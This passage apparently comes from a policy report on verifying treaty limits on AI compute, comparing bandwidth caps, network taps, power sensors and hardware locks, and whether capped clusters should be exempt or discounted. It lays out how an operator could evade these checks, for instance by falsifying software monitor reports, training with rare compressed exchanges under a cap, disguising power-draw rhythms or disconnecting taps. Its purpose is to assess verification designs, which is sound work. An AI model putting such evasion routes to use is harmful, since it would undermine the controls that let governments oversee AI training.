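Operators would have to change how they serve their models, because a model could no longer search the web or run a program from inside the rack. Instead, it would send out a request, a computer elsewhere would carry it out, and the result would come back as a new question. Lucid Computing expects only modest re-engineering for ordinary text services but much more disruption for fine-tuning and research.

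Loading a model would also be slow. At 1 Gbit/s, the 671 gigabytes of DeepSeek's V3 would take an hour and a half to reach a rack. Sarbakysh and Moskvin suggest an exception for loading, in which the model first goes to a server the inspectors trust. Slow links would also have some benefit for the operator, since they make a model harder to steal. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, already limits outgoing traffic for this reason.

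This approach leaves the chips unchanged. An operator who expelled the inspectors could therefore bypass the devices and reconnect the racks far faster than they could build a new data centre.

Lucid Computing has not yet built its design, but Sarbakysh and Moskvin built a simple monitor and tested it on four Nvidia A100 chips in two machines. Ordinary training of models with up to 8 billion parameters sent 2 to 3 gigabytes per second between the machines. Text inference sent about 10 kilobytes per second, and image generation sent up to 700 kilobytes per second. A limit of 1 megabyte per second easily separated training from inference.

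They also tried DiLoCo, the low-communication method, with an exchange every 500 steps. This cut total traffic from over 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes, but the data still moved in bursts of 150 to 200 MB/s, which set off the alarm.

A hard limit on traffic might not stop a run that monitoring can detect. In this experiment, a limit of 1 MB/s would have ruled out ordinary training but only delayed the low-communication version. At that rate, 10 terabytes would take 116 days to send, while 100 gigabytes would take 28 hours. Sarbakysh and Moskvin also acknowledge that an operator could easily falsify their monitor's reports, because it runs as software on the operator's own machines. They mention a separate prototype by a group called Amodo that limits traffic with dedicated network processors, which should be harder to falsify.

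### A cluster before and after the cap

A cluster of 100,000 H100s is just large enough to count under a threshold of 10²⁰ operations per second. In a standard Nvidia design that *DualPath* (2026) describes, each chip has its own 400 Gbit/s network card. The operator could divide the cluster into about 780 groups of 128 chips. Before the cap, each group can exchange data with the others at 128 × 400 Gbit/s, or 6.4 terabytes per second.

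Suppose each group holds a copy of a model with 671 billion parameters, the size of V3. With two bytes for each parameter, one set of weight updates is 1.34 terabytes. The time to send it is

*t* = 1.34 terabytes / (speed of the group's outside link).

The table gives this time at three speeds, and the total for a run of 235,000 steps. The last row is for an operator who also compresses each exchange by a factor of 146, as the team behind Covenant-72B did.

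| | No cap (6.4 TB/s) | Cap of 1 Gbit/s | Cap of 1 MB/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| One exchange | 0.2 seconds | 3 hours | 16 days |
| Exchange at every step | 14 hours | 80 years | 10,000 years |
| Exchange every 500 steps | 1.6 minutes | 58 days | 20 years |
| Every 500 steps, compressed | Under 1 second | 10 hours | 50 days |

A bandwidth cap of either 1 Gbit/s or 1 MB/s makes ordinary training impractical. But the 1 Gbit/s cap adds only two months to a run that exchanges updates every 500 steps, and it hardly slows a run that also compresses those updates. Even at 1 MB/s, the compressed run spends only 50 days on communication.

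These figures cover only communication. They leave out computation time, some of which could overlap with the exchanges, and the loss in quality when hundreds of groups train separately. By the rough formula in the last section, 780 groups would need 3.7 times as many operations as a single dense cluster. Nobody has shown that such heavy compression and such rare exchanges work together for a model of this size. The table also omits reinforcement learning, which consists mostly of inference, and methods that adjust only a small share of the weights. Sarbakysh and Moskvin did not test either of these.

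The most important omission is memory. Training takes more of it than inference does, because the chips must store gradients and other working data along with the weights. Lucid Computing puts the requirement at about 16 bytes per parameter with conventional methods and 8 with a very economical one. V3 would need between 5.4 and 10.7 terabytes. Each group of 128 H100s has 10.2 terabytes, enough to hold a full training copy with the economical method.

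A group of 16 H100s has 1.28 terabytes of memory, which is enough to run V3 but less than a quarter of what training it requires. To train V3, the operator would have to spread each copy over several groups, which would then have to send intermediate results over the slow links at every step. DiLoCo does not reduce that traffic. An inspector checking an exemption should therefore check the size of the groups as carefully as the speed of the links.

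Lucid Computing's design relies on the same effect. Lucid estimates that training a model of 60 trillion parameters, ten times the size its racks are meant to serve, would take at least 350 times as many chip-hours as normal. It produced the estimate with an AI model and describes it as engineering, not proof. The estimate also depends on the random router, and the factor might fall to 25 if the operator could choose which racks share a router.

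The protection is weaker for smaller models. Sixteen H100s could hold a training copy of a model with up to about 160 billion parameters, and the operator could train it across many groups that rarely exchange data. The cap therefore prevents a cluster from training only those models that are well above the size that fits in one group. If the parties worry about smaller models, the cap is not a functional difference in SALT II's sense.

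### Watching the work

A government could instead leave the cluster intact and monitor what it computes. Baker and colleagues designed six layers of verification, each meant to suffice on its own if fully developed. The layers are chip security features, network taps, power sensors, and three that rely on people: whistleblowers, staff interviews and intelligence agencies.

In the layers that use taps and sensors, the operator would declare each job, including its code, data and results. Taps on the network would record random samples of what the chips exchange. A small "trusted cluster" would then re-run parts of the declared jobs to see whether the results match. These parts could be a few hundred randomly chosen questions for inference, and would be stretches between two saved versions of the model for training. The inspectors would also use the sensors to estimate how much work the chips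 did in total, and check that the declared jobs account for nearly all of it.

This last comparison is necessary because a truthful record of what some chips did is not evidence of what the others did. It is imprecise because chips can run at anywhere from below 1 percent to around 90 percent of their maximum rate, and inspectors can't reliably infer the rate from power use. If inspectors could not account for a tenth of a cluster at the threshold, that tenth could complete a run of 10²⁶ operations in about 290 days.

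Recording the traffic is difficult too. A tap on a link carrying 100 gigabytes per second would fill a one-terabyte drive in ten seconds, so it can keep only samples. A tap higher in the network has less to record, but Cankaya points out in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* that it misses data exchanged between chips below it. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) places the tap on the data centre's links to the outside world. This would not directly prevent secret training, but it would make the trained model harder to get out.

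Power sensors could detect training by the rhythm of its power draw, which rises while chips compute a step and falls while they wait for data. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) treats detection as a statistical test of whether the facility is running its declared work or the operator has replaced inference with training. In its model, the training rhythm repeats roughly every one to two seconds. An operator who knows about the test has reason to disguise that rhythm.

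This proposal needs the most access. Inspectors would install devices throughout the cluster, perhaps one for every chip, and the operator would have to let the trusted cluster process its models and customers' data. Re-running a job also requires reproducible results, but ordinary chips can give slightly different answers to the same calculation. Sarbakysh and Moskvin report that two groups have built prototype taps, but Baker and colleagues say nobody has solved the central problem of proving from the recorded traffic that a cluster ran only the declared program.

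Monitoring also leaves the cluster physically able to train. An operator that disconnected the taps could start a training run the same day. Monitoring therefore does not supply a functional difference, and a rule that counts clusters by what they *could* train would still count a monitored cluster in full. Monitoring is closer to New START's inspections, because it looks for the hidden fact directly.

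### Inference with fast links, broken locks and trade secrets

Inference may come to need more outside bandwidth than these designs allow. AI agents working on long tasks return to the same text many times, so operators save the model's intermediate results on disk and reload them instead of reprocessing the text. *DualPath* identifies this reloading as a bottleneck. It describes machines with separate storage links of up to 400 Gbit/s, which is 400 times Lucid Computing's cap for an entire rack.

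Lucid's answer is to reprocess the whole text each time. It calculates that the resent text would fit under the cap, even with many images. But reprocessing uses chip time that saved results would spare, and Lucid acknowledges that random routing will probably slow the service under heavy load. Sarbakysh and Moskvin would let an operator negotiate a higher limit by showing that its inference needs one. That would help honest operators, but every increase also speeds up training. Their experiments used small models and did not include this kind of saving and reloading, so the objection remains unresolved.

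As models grow, operators need larger groups to serve them, but a larger group can also hold a larger model for training. Either the parties would have to keep raising the permitted group size, or operators could not serve the newest models from exempt clusters.

A second objection is that hardware locks have a poor record. Baker and colleagues cite a graduate student who broke a certified Intel security chip with a laptop in 2020. They also cite 55 weaknesses that Intel counted in 2024 in some of its own and AMD's security products. An owner of AI chips physically holds them and, if a government is behind the attempt to break the lock, has a large budget. If the lock is part of the chip, fixing a flaw may mean replacing the chip, and by their figures replacing 4 million H100s would cost $120 billion.

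They reply that the security could go in separate devices, which can be simpler than an AI chip and easier to replace. Both sides could examine the design, watch the manufacturing, and take random samples apart. Scher and Thiergart add that on-site inspectors can often substitute for technology that isn't ready. On-site inspection seems a good answer for a bandwidth cap, because an inspector can trace a cable, but it is weaker for locks inside a sealed chip.

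Operators may also worry about exposing their trade secrets. The cap clearly protects these better than re-running workloads does, because nobody needs to see the model or the customers' questions. The volume of traffic and the arrangement of the racks could still reveal something about the model. For re-running, Baker and colleagues propose that the inspecting side supply and secure the computers in the trusted cluster while the operator controls the building. The operator would search people as they left and limit the data going out, in some cases to only a "pass" or "fail".

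### Exemption or discount?

If inspectors have confirmed that a cluster consists of small groups with slow links, the parties could exempt it. Or they could count a fraction of its capacity, much as START I counted a bomber with twenty cruise missiles as ten warheads.

One way to set the fraction is to base it on how much the cap slows training. If Lucid Computing's factor of 350 were right, the cluster of 100,000 H100s would count as about 290 H100s, so a discount would hardly differ from an exemption. The main reason to use a larger fraction is that the owner might remove the cap.

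Let *P* be a country's ordinary capacity, *Q* its capacity in capped clusters, and *d* the fraction of *Q* that counts. The country complies if

*P* + *d* × *Q* ≤ *L*.

Its total capacity, *P* + *Q*, then cannot exceed *L*/*d*. If *d* is one tenth, a country that removed every cap would have at most ten times the ceiling. With an exemption, *d* is zero and there is no limit.

For example, suppose the ceiling is 4 × 10²⁰ operations per second, and a country has 2 × 10²⁰ in ordinary clusters and twenty capped clusters of 10²⁰ each. If capped clusters are exempt, the country has used half its allowance and can add any number of them. If they count at one tenth of their capacity, it has used the whole allowance and must give up some capacity elsewhere to build another. If it removed the caps, it would have 5.5 times the ceiling under either rule, and each of the twenty clusters could complete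 a run of 10²⁶ operations in about a month.

A discount of nine tenths seems better than a full exemption when the cap is made of cables and network devices, because technicians could undo it fairly quickly. An exemption gives owners the strongest reason to accept slow links and places no burden on a country that wants a lot of inference. The discount keeps most of that incentive and limits what a country could gain by expelling the inspectors. Nobody has measured how long the conversion would take, so the fraction would be a political compromise, as START I's was.

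It would be reasonable to exempt fixed sets if their locks had survived serious attempts to break them and the sets were too small to train any model the parties worried about. A cap that exists only in the operator's software should not reduce the count, because the operator could remove it by changing a setting.
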